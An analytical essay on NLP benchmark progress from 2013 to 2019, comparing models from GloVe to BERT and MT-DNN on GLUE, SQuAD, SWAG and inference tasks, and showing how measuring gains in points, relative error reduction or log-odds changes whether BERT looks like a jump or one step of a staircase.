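# Was NLP progress from 2013 to 2019 a jump or a staircase? How the choice of metric changes the answer

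## The models, benchmarks and scores from 2013 to 2019

Natural language processing (NLP) is the branch of computing that deals with human language, including translating it, answering questions about it and sorting texts by meaning. Researchers compare NLP systems on benchmarks, each of which is a fixed set of questions with known answers, plus a rule for scoring a system's answers. Between 2013 and 2019, scores on benchmarks of language understanding rose substantially. In the same years, the field adopted pretraining, which means training a model on general text or another task before applying it to the task at hand.

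Some people see a jump in the published scores in late 2018, when Google released a pretrained model called BERT. Others see the same scores as a staircase, with BERT as one step among several. A *jump* here means a single gain much larger than expected from the earlier trend. A *staircase* means a series of separate gains, none far larger than the others. Both definitions depend on the size of a gain, which depends on what it is measured against.

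### From word vectors to BERT

A neural network computes with numbers, so a language system has to start by turning words into numbers. Word2Vec (2013) and GloVe (2014) did this by processing a large amount of text and giving each word a list of numbers, called a word vector. Words that occur in similar surroundings get similar vectors. Each word has only one vector, so the network receives the same numbers for "bank" whether it means the side of a river or a business that lends money. The vectors also fill only the bottom layer of a system, and the layers above have to learn from the task's own examples.

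CoVe gave each word a vector that depends on the sentence it appears in. McCann, Bradbury and colleagues (2017), in *Learned in Translation*, trained a network to translate English into German, kept the part that processes the English, and attached its output for each word to that word's GloVe vector. That part was a BiLSTM, a network that goes through a text word by word in both directions, keeping a memory of what it has already processed.

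ELMo replaced translation with language modelling as the training task, which removed the need for translated text. A language model predicts the next word or, running backwards, the previous one. In *Deep contextualized word representations*, Peters, Neumann and colleagues (2018) trained their network on about 30 million sentences, then froze it and fed a weighted mix of all its layers into a separate system for each task.

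*Universal Language Model Fine-tuning for Text Classification* (Howard and Ruder, 2018) introduced ULMFiT, which did not use a separate system for the target task. Howard and Ruder pretrained a language model on 103 million words of Wikipedia, trained it further on text from the target task, and then turned the same network into a classifier, a procedure known as fine-tuning. They unfroze its layers one at a time from the top, so that the new training would not erase what the network had already learned. They tested it on six text-classification datasets that were mostly not used to test the other models here. On one of them, the IMDb film reviews, the error rate fell from 5.9 to 4.6 per cent.

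GPT, which OpenAI released in June 2018, also fine-tunes the whole pretrained model, but the model is a Transformer. In a Transformer, each position in the text uses information directly from other positions, without a memory passed from word to word. GPT processes text from left to right, so each word can use only what comes before it.

*BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) removed that restriction four months later. It hid 15 per cent of the word pieces in each text and trained a Transformer to predict them from the text on both sides. It also trained the model to judge whether one sentence followed another in the original text. BERT-base has 110 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), a size chosen to match GPT, and BERT-large has 340 million.

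Microsoft's MT-DNN is BERT-large with a further stage of training. In *Multi-Task Deep Neural Networks for Natural Language Understanding*, Liu, He and colleagues (2019) kept the pretraining unchanged, then trained the model on all the tasks of one benchmark together before fine-tuning it on each. They credit most of the gain to the joint training.

### The benchmarks

The Stanford Sentiment Treebank (2013) consists of sentences from film reviews. The system must classify each sentence as positive or negative or, in a harder version, rate it on a five-step scale. A made-up example of a negative sentence is "the jokes arrive late and tired".

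SNLI, introduced in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015), tests inference between two sentences. Crowdworkers read a photo caption and wrote one sentence that must be true of the photo (labelled entailment), one that might be true (neutral) and one that cannot be true (contradiction). For example, "Some men are playing a sport" follows from "A soccer game with multiple males playing", so that pair is labelled entailment. The dataset has about 570,000 pairs. MultiNLI uses the same task with sentences from ten kinds of source, including fiction, transcribed speech and government reports.

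SQuAD 1.1 is a reading test introduced in *SQuAD* (Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2016). Paid crowdworkers wrote more than 100,000 questions about Wikipedia passages, and each answer is a stretch of words from the passage. For example, one passage describes water vapour that "falls under gravity"; the question is "What causes precipitation to fall?" and the answer is "gravity". *Know What You Don't Know* (Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang, 2018) introduced SQuAD 2.0, which added over 50,000 questions that look answerable but are not, and on which the system has to abstain. One such question could be "What makes hail melt?", if the passage never mentions it.

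*SWAG* (Zellers, Bisk and colleagues, 2018) tests whether a system can choose what happens next from four options. In one example, a woman on stage takes a seat at the piano, and the right answer is that she "nervously sets her fingers on the keys". Zellers and colleagues used a language model to write the wrong endings, then removed those that simple classifiers could spot by style alone.

*GLUE* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2018) combines nine English tasks from existing datasets. They include the two-way sentiment task, MultiNLI, three tests of whether two sentences mean the same thing, and CoLA, in which the model judges whether a sentence is grammatical. In another task, adapted from SQuAD, the model gets a question, such as the one about precipitation, and one sentence from the passage, and must decide whether the sentence contains the answer.

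All of these benchmarks have long been saturated, meaning that leading systems score too close to the top for the results to separate them. In May 2019, Nangia and Bowman already judged in *Human vs. Muppet* that the remaining room for improvement on GLUE was quite limited.

### How the scoring works

Developers train a system on one part of a dataset, adjust it on a second (the development set), and report its score on a third (the test set), which they must not train on. For several benchmarks, the organisers keep the test answers private. Researchers upload their system's answers, a server scores them, and the result goes on a public ranking called the leaderboard.

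Most of the scores are accuracies: the percentage of questions with the right answer. SQuAD uses F1 as well, because an answer can be partly right. Precision is the share of the system's words that appear in the reference answer, recall is the share of the reference answer's words that the system found, and

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

If the reference answer is "David Bevington" and the system returns "scholar David Bevington", precision is 2/3, recall is 1 and F1 is 0.8. GLUE's paraphrase tasks, which have yes-or-no labels, also use F1, with precision and recall computed over the pairs that count as paraphrases.

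CoLA uses the Matthews correlation. With TP and TN for correct "yes" and "no" answers, and FP and FN for wrong ones, it is

(TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)).

CoLA is scored by Matthews correlation, which runs from −1 to 1, with 0 for uninformed guessing. If 70 per cent of the test sentences are grammatical, a system that approves every sentence has an accuracy of 70 per cent, but its Matthews correlation counts as 0. This makes CoLA scores look low. After multiplication by 100, averaged GloVe vectors scored 0.0 and BERT-large scored 60.5.

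The GLUE score is the unweighted average of the scores on the nine tasks. Where a task has two metrics, the server averages those first. Because the GLUE score combines accuracies, F1 scores and correlations, 100 minus the score is not strictly an error rate.

### The scores

All figures are test scores from 0 to 100. They are F1 for the two SQuAD columns and accuracy for SWAG, SNLI, MultiNLI and two-way sentiment. The MultiNLI scores are for the half of the test set that comes from the same sources as the training data. Except where marked, the SQuAD scores from ELMo onwards are for single models, not ensembles, which combine the answers of several models.

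| Date | System | GLUE | SWAG | SQuAD 1.1 | SQuAD 2.0 | SNLI | MultiNLI | Sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aug 2015 | Word-feature classifier | | | | | 78.2 | | |
| June 2016 | Logistic regression | | | 51.0 | | | | |
| Oct 2016 | Wang and Jiang's neural network | | | 70.3 | | | | |
| Nov 2016 | Best published system | | | 77.8 | | | | |
| 2016 | Best entries in the CoVe paper's comparison | | | | | 88.0 | | 89.7 |
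| 2017 | CoVe | | | | | 88.1 | | 90.3 |
| 2017 | Best other single systems | | | 84.4 | | 88.6 | | 91.8 |
| Feb 2018 | ELMo in task-specific systems | | | 85.8 | | 88.7 | | |
| 2018 (GLUE launch) | Averaged GloVe vectors | 58.9 | | | | | 56.0 | 80.0 |
| 2018 (GLUE launch) | BiLSTM on GloVe vectors | 63.9 | | | | | 70.3 | 85.9 |
| 2018 (GLUE launch) | BiLSTM with CoVe | 64.0 | | | | | 64.5 | 88.5 |
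| 2018 (GLUE launch) | Best ELMo system | 70.0 | | | | | 74.1 | 90.4 |
| Before GPT | Best earlier result on each task | | | | | | 80.6 | 93.2 |
| June 2018 | Strong SQuAD 1.1 system, tried on 2.0 | | | 86 | 66 | | | |
| June 2018 | GPT | 72.8 | 78.0 | | | 89.9 | 82.1 | 91.3 |
| Aug 2018 | ESIM (an inference network) with GloVe | | 52.7 | | | | | |
| Aug 2018 | ESIM with ELMo | | 59.2 | | | | | |
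| Oct 2018 | BERT-large | 80.5 | 86.3 | 91.8 | 83.1 | 91.0 | 86.7 | 94.9 |
| Nov 2018 | GPT with extra training on labelled tasks | 76.9 | | | | | 80.8 | 93.1 |
| Dec 2018 | Best leaderboard entries without BERT | | | 91.7 (ensemble) | 78.0 | | | |
| Feb 2019 | MT-DNN | 82.7 | | | | 91.6 | 86.7 | 95.6 |
| Apr 2019 | MT-DNN with distillation | 83.7 | | | | | | |
| May 2019 | MT-DNN, leaderboard entry | 83.9 | | | | | 87.9 | 95.6 |

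GPT came out before SWAG, so its SWAG score is later than the date in its row. The ELMo team's SQuAD result dates back to November 2017, when the team's ensemble led the leaderboard with 87.4. The 77.8 for November 2016 comes from *NewsQA* (2016), which introduced a rival reading test partly because SQuAD scores were rising so fast.

MT-DNN has three GLUE scores because its developers kept improving it. The original paper reports 82.7. *Improving Multi-Task Deep Neural Networks via Knowledge Distillation for Natural Language Understanding* (2019) reached 83.7 with the same architecture by training the network partly on the outputs of other trained models. Nangia and Bowman recorded the third score, 83.9, from the leaderboard on 24 May 2019, under the name BigBird. XLNet, RoBERTa and T5, the best-known successors of 2019, all came later.

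Only three of the benchmarks have scores from before 2018: the sentiment treebank, SNLI and SQuAD 1.1. On the treebank's five-class version, the best score rose from 53.1 in 2016 to 53.7 with CoVe and 54.7 with ELMo. SQuAD 2.0, SWAG and GLUE all date from 2018. Wang and colleagues scored all the older methods on GLUE that year, so its rows from GloVe to BERT are not a timeline, and there are no GLUE scores from 2014 or 2016. They also used the same training settings for every task, and they warn that their single-task systems are generally not the best available.

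The GLUE rows also differ in more than their pretraining. The CoVe system that scored 64.0 learned each task separately, while the ELMo system that scored 70.0 learned all nine together and used an attention mechanism. With separate training and no attention, as in the CoVe system, ELMo scored 66.4.

WNLI is a small GLUE task about what a pronoun refers to. When GLUE launched, no system beat the 65.1 that comes from always giving the more common answer. BERT scored exactly 65.1, and GPT scored 53.4. Averaged over nine tasks, that difference accounts for 1.3 of the 7.7 points between GPT and BERT on GLUE, and it does not reflect better understanding of language. Devlin and colleagues leave WNLI out of their own average and count the two halves of MultiNLI separately. On that average, the ELMo system scores 71.0, GPT 75.1, BERT-base 79.6 and BERT-large 82.1. The best results from before GPT,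 picked task by task from different systems, average 74.0, which is 1.1 points below GPT and 3.0 above the ELMo system.

There are four ways to measure a gain in this table. The first is in points, the difference between two scores. The second is relative error reduction, the share of the previous system's shortfall from 100 that the new one removes. The third is the share of the gap between the previous score and a human score that the new system closes. The fourth is the number of years the earlier trend would have needed to produce the same gain.

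## One jump or several steps: the two readings in accuracy points

Devlin and colleagues presented BERT's gains in points, meaning the difference between two scores. Points alone can support either reading, a jump or several steps, depending on which scores people compare.

### The case for a jump

BERT raised the best GLUE score from 72.8 to 80.5, a gain of 7.7 points. No other system in the score table gained as much on GLUE over the one before it. BERT also beat the best leaderboard entry on SQuAD 2.0 by 5.1 F1 and beat GPT on MultiNLI by 4.6 points.

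BERT also set records on eleven tasks at once: eight of the nine GLUE tasks, both versions of SQuAD, and SWAG. For each task, Devlin and colleagues took the same pretrained model, added a small output layer and fine-tuned the whole model. Researchers had designed many of the earlier record holders for one kind of task. ELMo, for instance, reached its SQuAD score inside a network with special layers for matching a question to a passage.

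GPT had also used one design for many tasks, but in the comparison by Devlin and colleagues it scored below the earlier record on sentiment, on MRPC (a paraphrase task made from news sentences) and on RTE (a small inference task). BERT beat the best earlier score on all eight tasks, by margins from 1.7 points on sentiment to 15.1 on CoLA.

The result surprised the people who had built the benchmark. In their GLUE paper, Wang and colleagues wrote that solving it was "beyond the capabilities of current models and methods". One of them, Samuel Bowman, said in Quanta Magazine's *Machines Beat Humans on a Reading Test. But Do They Understand?* (2019) that when GPT took the lead in June 2018, he still assumed the field had a long way to go. Then BERT's scores on many tasks came "close to what we thought would be the limit", and he said the general reaction was incredulity. The magazine expressed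 the improvement in school grades, as a rise from a D-plus to a B-minus in six months.

A year later, nearly every system on the GLUE leaderboard used BERT in some form. Google had made this easy by releasing the code and the pretrained model. Fine-tuning took at most an hour on one of Google's specialised chips.

The D-plus in this account is a score of 69, slightly below the 70.0 in the published GLUE paper. The rise from 69 to BERT's 80.5 is 11.5 points. GPT had already added 3.8 of those points in June, and BERT added the other 7.7, about two thirds of the rise.

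The New York Times told a similar story about SWAG in *Finally, A Machine That Can Finish Your Sentence* (Metz, 2018). According to Pulse Nigeria's copy of the article, people answered more than 88 per cent of the questions correctly, while AI systems from the lab that built the test scored around 60 per cent. Two months after the test came out, BERT scored 86.3 per cent. *Natural Language Processing Models Get Literate*, a look back on 2019 by the teaching site deeplearning.ai, described BERT as pretraining's "first breakout success".

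By early July 2019, the best GLUE score was 88.4, 1.3 points above the human baseline. Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues (2019) concluded in *SuperGLUE* that GLUE was "no longer a suitable metric" for progress towards its larger goals, and they introduced a harder benchmark little more than a year after GLUE. They kept GLUE's two hardest tasks and chose six new ones. They ran a BERT-based system on the candidates and dropped those that were too easy for it.

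SuperGLUE is good evidence that progress was fast but weaker evidence for a jump, because a quick staircase would also have left little room for improvement on GLUE. The best GLUE score rose by 18.4 points between the benchmark's launch and July 2019. BERT accounted for 7.7 of those points and later systems for 7.9. Some of the later progress was also narrow. On WNLI, the pronoun task, researchers raised accuracy from 65.1 to 90.4 by generating extra training examples. A gain of that size adds 2.8 points to the nine-task average.

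### The case for a staircase

Some researchers thought the decisive change came before BERT. In mid-2018, Ruder's *NLP's ImageNet moment has arrived* announced a "watershed moment" based on ELMo, ULMFiT and GPT. ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs. In 2012 a neural network won the ImageNet recognition contest by a wide margin, and researchers then found they could reuse networks trained on those photographs for other vision tasks. Ruder expected pretrained language models to play the same role for text.

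Ruder's argument was about how much of the network was pretrained. Word vectors fill only the bottom layer, and they had typically added two or three points on tasks with little training data. The three new methods pretrained the whole language model. Ruder predicted that within a year practitioners would probably download pretrained language models instead of word vectors. They did, and many of them downloaded BERT. On this view, BERT was the next result from a method already shown to work.

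Ruder had helped to develop ULMFiT, so he was not a neutral judge. He also called the change a "step change", which is closer to a jump than to a staircase. So his essay is strong evidence against dating the break to October 2018, but much weaker evidence that there was no break. A Manning textbook chapter dates the change more loosely, reporting that people often call the whole of 2018 "an inflection point".

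Bowman, who recalled the incredulity over BERT, also gave a plainer account of progress as a staircase. Bowman's (2019) talk, *Evaluating Recent Progress Toward General-Purpose Language Understanding Models*, presented GLUE's history as a series of named systems, with a short reason for each advance. Bowman described ELMo as "the first major success with language model pretraining", attributed the advances of GPT, BERT and MT-DNN to changes in design or training method, and attributed RoBERTa's to longer training on more data. The two accounts are compatible, since a researcher can be astonished by a step and still see it as one of several.

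BERT, too, combined ingredients that already existed separately. Omer Levy, a researcher at Facebook, told Quanta Magazine that it brought together a pretrained language model, the Transformer's attention mechanism, and reading in both directions.

From averaged GloVe vectors to the May 2019 leaderboard entry of MT-DNN, the steps in the GLUE score are:

- +5.0 for a BiLSTM on GloVe vectors
- +0.1 for CoVe
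- +6.0 for ELMo
- +2.8 for GPT
- +7.7 for BERT
- +3.4 for MT-DNN

BERT's step is the largest, but it is only 1.7 points larger than ELMo's and makes up less than a third of the 25-point total. The six steps come close to a staircase, though BERT's is more than twice the average of the other five.

The size of the steps depends on which systems are listed. The list leaves out GenSen, an earlier system that turns each sentence into a single vector, which scored 66.2 when Wang and colleagues tested it. Bowman's talk places systems of this kind just before ELMo. If GenSen replaces CoVe, the steps before GPT become 5.0, 2.3 and 3.8 points, and BERT's 7.7 stands out more.

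A different choice of scores gives the staircase reading more support. Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues summarised the same history with four scores: 63.7 for the strongest system without multi-task training or pretraining above the word level, 66.5 for a system with ELMo, 72.8 for GPT and 80.2 for BERT. The steps are 2.8, 6.3 and 7.4 points, so GPT's is nearly as large as BERT's. Their ELMo score matches that of a system that learned each task separately, as GPT and BERT did, so it is a fairer starting point for GPT than the 70.0 of the system that learned all nine tasks together.

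GPT's score may also have understated what the model could do. Liu and colleagues list a version of GPT with extra training on labelled tasks at 76.9, about halfway between GPT and BERT. This version appeared a month after BERT, so it was not a step towards BERT, but it suggests that BERT's 7.7-point lead over GPT partly reflects how little researchers had yet got out of GPT. Of the 4.1 points this version gained, 1.3 came from WNLI, as with BERT.

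On the other benchmarks, BERT's gain is often smaller, and sometimes it is not the largest. The table shows each system's gain over the best earlier score in the comparison.

| Benchmark | ELMo | GPT | BERT | MT-DNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLUE | +6.0 | +2.8 | +7.7 | +3.4 |
| SWAG | +6.5 | +18.8 | +8.3 | |
| SQuAD 1.1 (F1) | +1.4 | | +1.5 | |
| SQuAD 2.0 (F1) | | | +5.1 | |
| SNLI | +0.1 | +1.2 | +0.9 | +0.6 |
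| MultiNLI | | +1.5 | +4.6 | +1.2 |
| Two-way sentiment | | −1.9 | +1.7 | +0.7 |

ELMo's GLUE gain counts from the CoVe system. On SQuAD 1.1, ELMo's gain compares single models and BERT's compares ensembles.

SWAG is the clearest case against a jump with BERT. Accuracy rose by 27.1 points from the best ELMo system to BERT, and this was the comparison that made the news. But GPT scored 78.0, already 18.8 points above the ELMo system. OpenAI had released GPT two months before SWAG came out, so a model older than the test could achieve most of the improvement.

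The size of BERT's gain on SQuAD 1.1 depends on whether the comparison includes leaderboard entries without an up-to-date public description. Among published single models, BERT scored 91.8 F1, 6.0 points above ELMo's 85.8. But by December 2018 other teams had raised the best single-model score on the leaderboard to 90.5, so BERT's lead over them was 1.3 points, or 1.5 between ensembles. BERT was also trained on a second set of questions, TriviaQA, which added 0.1 to 0.4 points. The biggest steps on this benchmark came in 2016, when the best score rose by 19.3 points between June and October, as a neural network replaced a logistic regression, and by another 7.5 by November.

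On SNLI, no step is much larger than one accuracy point, and BERT's step is measured from another system's score of 90.1. In named-entity recognition, where a system marks the names of people, places and organisations in a text, Devlin and colleagues reported an F1 of 92.8 for BERT, above ELMo's 92.2 but below the existing record of 93.1.

BERT's step on GLUE also combines the effects of a new method and a larger model. On the average without WNLI, BERT-base scored 4.5 points higher than GPT, which is the same size, and the larger BERT-large added another 2.5 points.

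### What a point is worth

Measuring progress in accuracy points requires no assumption about a human score, an earlier trend or how hard the last few questions are. Where every question counts equally, points also have a direct practical meaning. BERT's 8.3-point lead over GPT on SWAG means 83 more correct endings per 1,000 questions. If a company's staff correct each wrong answer by hand, a five-point gain saves them 50 corrections per 1,000 answers, whether the old system scored 60 or 90. Points are the right measure for this purpose, because converting them to another measure would hide the saving.

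The GLUE score loses some of this meaning because its questions do not count equally. WNLI has 146 test examples and the sentiment task has about 1,800, but both tasks have the same weight in the average. One more correct WNLI answer therefore raises the GLUE score about twelve times as much as one more correct sentiment answer. On CoLA, a point is 0.01 on a correlation coefficient and does not correspond to a fixed number of correctly classified sentences.

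About 4.5 of BERT's 7.7 points came from CoLA, RTE and WNLI, which have 8,500, 2,500 and 634 training examples, and the 1.3 points from WNLI are uninformative. The four tasks with the most training data, each with at least 67,000 examples, together contributed about 1.6 points. So the gain that looks most like a jump came largely from tasks with little training data. The gains on CoLA and RTE are real and matter to anyone with few labelled examples, but they do not mean that BERT was 7.7 points better at a typical language task.

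Points mislead most when people compare gains from different parts of the scale. Scores can't exceed 100, so there is less room for gains near the top. The best SQuAD 1.1 ensemble before BERT scored 91.7, so even a perfect system would have gained only 8.3 points. BERT would have needed 99.4 to match its 7.7-point gain on GLUE, while the human baseline on SQuAD was 91.2. We can't tell from the points alone whether BERT's 1.5-point gain on SQuAD was a minor refinement or a considerable achievement.

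This weakens part of the case for a staircase. The gains on SQuAD 1.1 and SNLI would look much the same whether BERT was an ordinary step or a large advance, because scores were already near the maximum. MT-DNN also had limited room to improve on GLUE, since it started from BERT's 80.5. Measured in points, a series of equally impressive advances would look like shrinking gains.

Low starting points have the opposite effect. The 19.3-point gain on SQuAD 1.1 in 2016 started from 51.0, when the dataset had only just been released and nobody had yet tuned a neural network to it. On SWAG, GPT gained 18.8 points from a start of 59.2, with 40.8 points available, while BERT started at 78.0, with 22.0 available. GPT's gain was more than twice as large as BERT's, but it also had nearly twice as much room. Random guessing also raises the bottom of the scale. On a test with four options, guessing scores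 25, so a score of 52.7 is less than halfway from guessing to a perfect score.

The results on SQuAD 2.0 and MultiNLI are harder to reconcile with the staircase reading. BERT gained 5.1 points on SQuAD 2.0 and 4.6 on MultiNLI, even though the starting scores, 78.0 and 82.1, were not low. Its gain on MultiNLI was three times GPT's, from a higher starting point. The 100-point limit can't explain that larger gain, because it can only make gains look smaller.

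### Where the two readings part

Supporters of both readings can accept every score above. They disagree on four questions.

Anyone who thinks a point near the top of the scale shouldn't count the same as a point further down will prefer to measure the share of errors a system removes, as *Contextual Word Representations* (2019) does for ELMo and BERT.

It is unclear which human score, if any, should mark the end of the scale. On SWAG, an expert scored 85.0 and the combined answers of five annotators scored 88.0, each on a sample of 100 questions. BERT scored 86.3, which is above the expert but below the combined annotators.

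A gain of 7.7 points in four months is a jump only if progress had been much slower before. GLUE is too new to show the earlier trend, so that has to come from older benchmarks or from perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts words.

The size of each step depends on which earlier result it is measured against. On GLUE, GPT gains 2.8 points over one ELMo system and 6.3 over another. On SQuAD 1.1, BERT gains 6.0 F1 over the published ELMo system but 1.3 over the best single model on the leaderboard.

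## Counting the share of errors removed instead of points gained

BERT's 1.5-point gain on SQuAD 1.1 started from 91.7, where only 8.3 points were left to gain. Relative error reduction takes this into account by dividing each gain by the shortfall that the previous system left:

relative error reduction = (new score − old score) / (100 − old score)

BERT removed 18 per cent of the errors on SQuAD 1.1 (1.5 / 8.3) and 28 per cent on GLUE (7.7 / 27.2). Its GLUE gain is about five times its SQuAD gain in points, but only about one and a half times as large when measured by the share of errors removed.

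When the score is an accuracy, the shortfall from 100 per cent is the error rate, so the share removed is a share of actual mistakes. On MultiNLI, GPT made 179 errors per 1,000 questions and BERT made 133, a net reduction of 46 errors, or 26 per cent. The figure is net because BERT may also have got some questions wrong that GPT got right.

### Log error and log-odds

Relative reductions can't simply be added, because if one system halves the errors and the next halves them again, a quarter of the errors remain. Taking logarithms makes them additive. With the score p written as a fraction of 1, log error is −ln(1 − p). A system that removes a share r of the errors multiplies 1 − p by 1 − r, so it raises log error by −ln(1 − r), whatever the starting score. Rises from 60 to 80, from 80 to 90 and from 90 to 95 are worth 20, 10 and 5 points, but each one halves the errors and adds 0.69 to log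 error. If every new system halved the errors, progress would flatten out on a chart of points but form a straight line on a chart of log error.

Counting the share of errors removed can reverse a conclusion about a whole field. On a log error scale, scores on almost all of the common image recognition benchmarks kept rising, and on several of them, including ImageNet, the rise was close to a straight line. The same progress looked like a slowdown when measured by accuracy, because the gains had become smaller by 2017.

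The log scale treats halving the errors as the same achievement at every error rate. That is natural if errors shrink by a constant proportion each year, but less so if the easy errors go first and the last few are of a different kind.

Relative error reduction also stays the same if we adjust scores for guessing. On a four-option test like SWAG, guessing scores 25. Rescaling so that 25 becomes 0 and 100 stays at 100 multiplies every gain and every shortfall from 100 by 4/3, so their ratio doesn't change.

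However, log error treats the two ends of the scale differently. A rise from 98 to 99 counts as 0.69 because it halves the errors, while a rise from 1 to 2 counts as only 0.01, even though it doubles the correct answers. Log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), are symmetric, so both rises count as 0.70. A score of 50 has log-odds of 0, a score of 90 has 2.2 and a score of 10 has −2.2. Chess ratings use the same idea, since a fixed difference in rating corresponds to fixed odds of winning. Log-odds and log error give almost the same distances near the top of the scale, but they differ in the middle because log-odds also count the growth in correct answers.

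### The scores recalculated

The steps on GLUE, from averaged GloVe vectors to the May 2019 entry of MT-DNN, look like this:

| System | Points gained | Share of the shortfall removed | Distance in log error |
|---|---|---|---|
| BiLSTM on GloVe vectors | 5.0 | 12% | 0.13 |
| CoVe | 0.1 | 0.3% | 0.00 |
| ELMo | 6.0 | 17% | 0.18 |
| GPT | 2.8 | 9% | 0.10 |
| BERT | 7.7 | 28% | 0.33 |
| MT-DNN | 3.4 | 17% | 0.19 |

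BERT stands out more in log error than in points. Its step is 1.8 times the size of ELMo's in log error, compared with 1.3 times in points, and its share of the total improvement rises from 31 to 36 per cent. But MT-DNN's step also grows relative to ELMo's, from little more than half the size in points to slightly larger in log error.

The four-score history in Wang and colleagues' SuperGLUE paper changes in the same direction, with ELMo reducing the shortfall by 8 per cent, GPT by 19 and BERT by 27. GPT's step is nearly as large as BERT's in points but clearly smaller as a share of the shortfall.

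Progress after BERT looks more impressive on this scale. The best GLUE score in early July 2019 was 88.4, so BERT's successors had removed 41 per cent of the shortfall that BERT left. The last part of that rise, from 83.9 to 88.4, took about six weeks and removed 28 per cent of the remaining shortfall, the same share as BERT had removed. Up to 2.8 of those 4.5 points may come from extra training examples for WNLI, the pronoun task. Without those 2.8 points, the reduction would be about 11 per cent.

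The GLUE score mixes accuracies with correlations, so its shortfall from 100 is not an error rate, and "BERT removed 28 per cent of the errors on GLUE" is imprecise. The table compares BERT-large with the best earlier score on each task to show whether the average misleads. The figures come from Devlin and colleagues, who leave out WNLI.

| GLUE task | Training examples | Points gained | Share of the shortfall removed |
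|---|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI | 392,000 | 4.6 | 26% |
| QQP (do two questions mean the same?) | 363,000 | 1.8 | 6% |
| QNLI (does the sentence hold the answer?) | 108,000 | 5.3 | 42% |
| Sentiment | 67,000 | 1.7 | 25% |
| CoLA (grammaticality) | 8,500 | 15.1 | 28% |
| STS-B (similarity of two sentences) | 5,700 | 5.5 | 29% |
| MRPC (news paraphrases) | 3,500 | 3.3 | 24% |
| RTE (small inference task) | 2,500 | 8.4 | 22% |

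The average of these eight reductions is 25 per cent, close to the 28 per cent from the GLUE score, so mixing metrics does little harm here. BERT's gain in points came largely from tasks with little training data, above all CoLA. But as shares of the shortfall, the 15.1 points gained on CoLA and the 1.7 gained on sentiment are nearly equal, and the largest reduction is on QNLI, which has 108,000 training examples. The reduction is between 22 and 42 per cent on seven of the eight tasks. The advance was therefore broader than it appears when measured in points, which is evidence for the jump reading.

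BERT's step still combines a new method with a larger model. On the average without WNLI, BERT-base removed 18 per cent of the shortfall left by GPT, a model of the same size. BERT-large then removed 12 per cent of the remaining shortfall. Without the increase in size, BERT's step would have been about as large as ELMo's or MT-DNN's.

The other benchmarks give a mixed result. Each figure uses the same pair of scores as the earlier table of gains in points.

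| Benchmark | ELMo | GPT | BERT | MT-DNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWAG | 14% | 46% | 38% | |
| SQuAD 1.1 (F1) | 9% | | 18% | |
| SQuAD 2.0 (F1) | | | 23% | |
| SNLI | 1% | 11% | 9% | 7% |
| MultiNLI | | 8% | 26% | 9% |
| Two-way sentiment | | −28% | 25% | 14% |

The clearest sign of a jump in the recalculated scores is on MultiNLI, where BERT removed about three times as large a share of errors as GPT or MT-DNN did. On sentiment, GPT made 28 per cent more errors than the best earlier system, while BERT made a quarter fewer.

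On SWAG, by contrast, GPT's step is still larger than BERT's. It is more than twice as large in points, though relative error reduction removes most of that difference. In log-odds, the scores of 52.7, 59.2, 78.0 and 86.3 become 0.11, 0.37, 1.27 and 1.84. The steps are then 0.26 for ELMo, 0.89 for GPT and 0.57 for BERT, so GPT's lead over BERT is larger in log-odds than in relative error reduction. BERT's step on SWAG is not the largest on any measure used here.

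The same is true of SQuAD 1.1 if the comparison includes 2016. The first neural network removed 39 per cent of the shortfall left by the logistic regression, and the best published system removed another 25 per cent within a month. BERT removed 18 per cent, less than either, even though this measure corrects for its high starting point.

### What the developers advertised

The papers behind these systems reported progress in different ways. Peters and colleagues advertised relative error reductions of up to 20 per cent for ELMo, and their results listed both points and relative reductions, which can differ widely. ELMo added 3.2 points in both semantic role labelling (working out who did what to whom) and coreference resolution (finding the phrases that refer to the same thing). The relative reductions were 17.2 and 9.8 per cent respectively, because the baseline scores were 81.4 and 67.2.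 A gain of 2.1 points in named-entity recognition was a 21 per cent reduction, while a larger gain of 3.3 points on five-class sentiment was a reduction of only 6.8 per cent. Peters and colleagues measured all of these against their own baseline systems, so their percentages, including the one for SQuAD, can be larger than those measured against the best earlier result.

Howard and Ruder claimed that ULMFiT reduced error by 18 to 24 per cent "on the majority of datasets". Error fell by that much on three of the six datasets, one short of a majority: 22 per cent on the IMDb film reviews, 24 on the AG news topics and 18 on the two-way version of the Yelp reviews. The other three reductions are 8, 5 and 2 per cent. The smallest is on the five-class Yelp reviews, where the error rate fell from 30.58 to 29.98 per cent. That drop of 0.60 points is larger than the 0.48-point drop on the two-way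 version, which is an 18 per cent reduction only because the error rate there was already below 3 per cent.

Devlin and colleagues reported BERT's gains in points. The four gains in their abstract range from 1.5 to 7.7 points, or from 18 to 28 per cent of the shortfall. They wrote some of the point gains with a percentage sign, such as 4.6% for MultiNLI, where the relative reduction is 26 per cent. A reader who compared the "up to 20%" in the ELMo paper's introduction with the "4.6%" in the BERT paper's abstract could easily conclude that ELMo was the bigger advance.

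In *Contextual Word Representations*, Noah Smith reports the share of errors removed by both ELMo and BERT. For ELMo, he gives reductions of 9 per cent on SQuAD, 16 per cent in role labelling, 4 per cent in named-entity recognition and 10 per cent in coreference resolution. All four match the published scores when measured from the best earlier single system. For BERT, he gives further reductions relative to ELMo of 45 per cent "on the first task and 7% on the second", and 66 per cent on SWAG.

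The SQuAD figure is close to what the ensemble scores give, since a rise from 87.4 to 93.2 removes 46 per cent of the shortfall from 100. The 7 per cent seems to belong to named-entity recognition, the third task in Smith's list, rather than role labelling, the second. Devlin and colleagues did not test BERT on role labelling, but in named-entity recognition BERT's 92.8 against ELMo's 92.2 is a reduction of 7 to 8 per cent. Smith also gives ELMo a 5 per cent reduction on SWAG compared with word vectors that ignore context, but the test scores of 52.7 and 59.2 give 14 per cent, and the development scores give 15.

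The large figures for BERT are correct as comparisons with ELMo, but they include gains that other systems made before BERT. On SWAG, GPT had already removed 46 per cent of the errors left by the ELMo system, and BERT removed 38 per cent of the rest. On SQuAD, other teams had raised the best ensemble score from 87.4 to 91.7 before BERT, removing 34 per cent of the errors, and BERT then removed 18 per cent of those that remained. Smith's comparison shows that the field advanced a great deal in the year after ELMo, but not that one system was responsible.

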